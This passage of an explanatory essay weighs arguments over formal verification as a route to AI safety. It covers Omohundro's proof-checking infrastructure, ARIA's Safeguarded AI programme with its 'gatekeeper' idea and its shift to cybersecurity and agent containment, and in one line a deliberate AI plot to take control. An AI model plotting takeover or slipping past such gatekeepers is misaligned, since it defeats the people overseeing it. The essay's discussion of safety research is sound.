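Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, argues more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof only moves the problem, because the developer still has to convince others that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer developers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

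One reply is that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the proponents make. A comment displayed with the essay correctly points out that showing that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens does not require simulating a human body. But Dickson's objection does apply to another system that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

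Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. Bridge engineers follow rules whose limits they know instead of simulating every atom, and a program could check that a design follows those rules. A proof also doesn't need to predict everything. For example, the conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can move, without anyone calculating its path.

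Such rules work well for bridges, but even there people's reactions can matter. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed slightly from side to side, and pedestrians adjusted their steps in ways that increased the sway. Engineers were able to fix it with dampers because walking is regular enough to measure and the bridge did not change how people walk elsewhere. No known law comparable to the conservation of energy describes how a ward manager responds to good advice.

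Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that, even without people involved, a program could send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. To prove that this will never happen, the verifier would need to know about every system the program might contact. Omohundro proposes protecting the infrastructure itself and having it refuse any request from an AI system that does not come with a proof that the request follows the rules. This shifts the work to whoever writes the rules, but they need to know only their own system.

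Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans could exist only if accurate models of the world are possible. This argument has some force when the danger is a deliberate plot to take control, which would need good predictions. It has less force when the danger is a side effect. Navigation apps can fill quiet streets with traffic without predicting anything about the residents, so a machine can change a fact that nobody can model.

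The other argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it is the best reason to write one. But some approaches can depend on their assumptions more than others. A trial on real wards measures harm from all causes, including reactions nobody foresaw, although it cannot detect very small risks or show that the result will last. A proof can deal with very small risks, but only from causes in the model, so a developer who uses it instead of a trial loses the evidence about harm from other causes.

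### What engineers have verified so far

Safety proofs have succeeded mostly in software, where they depend on few facts about people. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. Verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood these attacks. The proofs did not depend on predicting the attackers, because a program can be correct for every input that anyone could send.

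Dickson's example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the tool did not reduce the rest.

Proofs about what neural networks have learned are at an earlier stage. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes extracting the method a network had learned for adding numbers, turning it into ordinary code and proving the code correct for all numbers. He calls this a toy example.

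The largest attempt to go further has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed and first directed. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would develop methods for safety-critical uses.

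The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing teams finish their work. One of those teams had interviewed more than 80 people about the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and their targets include the containment of AI agents and the code on Android phones.

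ARIA attributes the decision to the speed of AI progress, which made secure software more urgent and undermined its hope that companies might not make risky AI openly available. It does not say that modelling people proved too hard, so the decision is not evidence for the critics. But the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, will do less to test whether guarantees can hold when people are involved.

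In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. The plan includes tools that compare incoming observations with the model of the environment. It also asks whether institutions can absorb the technology without people losing the means to keep those institutions working in their interests, but it treats this as a question for social scientists rather than something for the verifier to check.

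Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether models of epidemics, ecosystems and economies are consistent instead of whether they are correct. Such a check would find contradictions that people might miss, but a consistent model of a hospital could still wrongly assume that frequent paging doesn't tire nurses.
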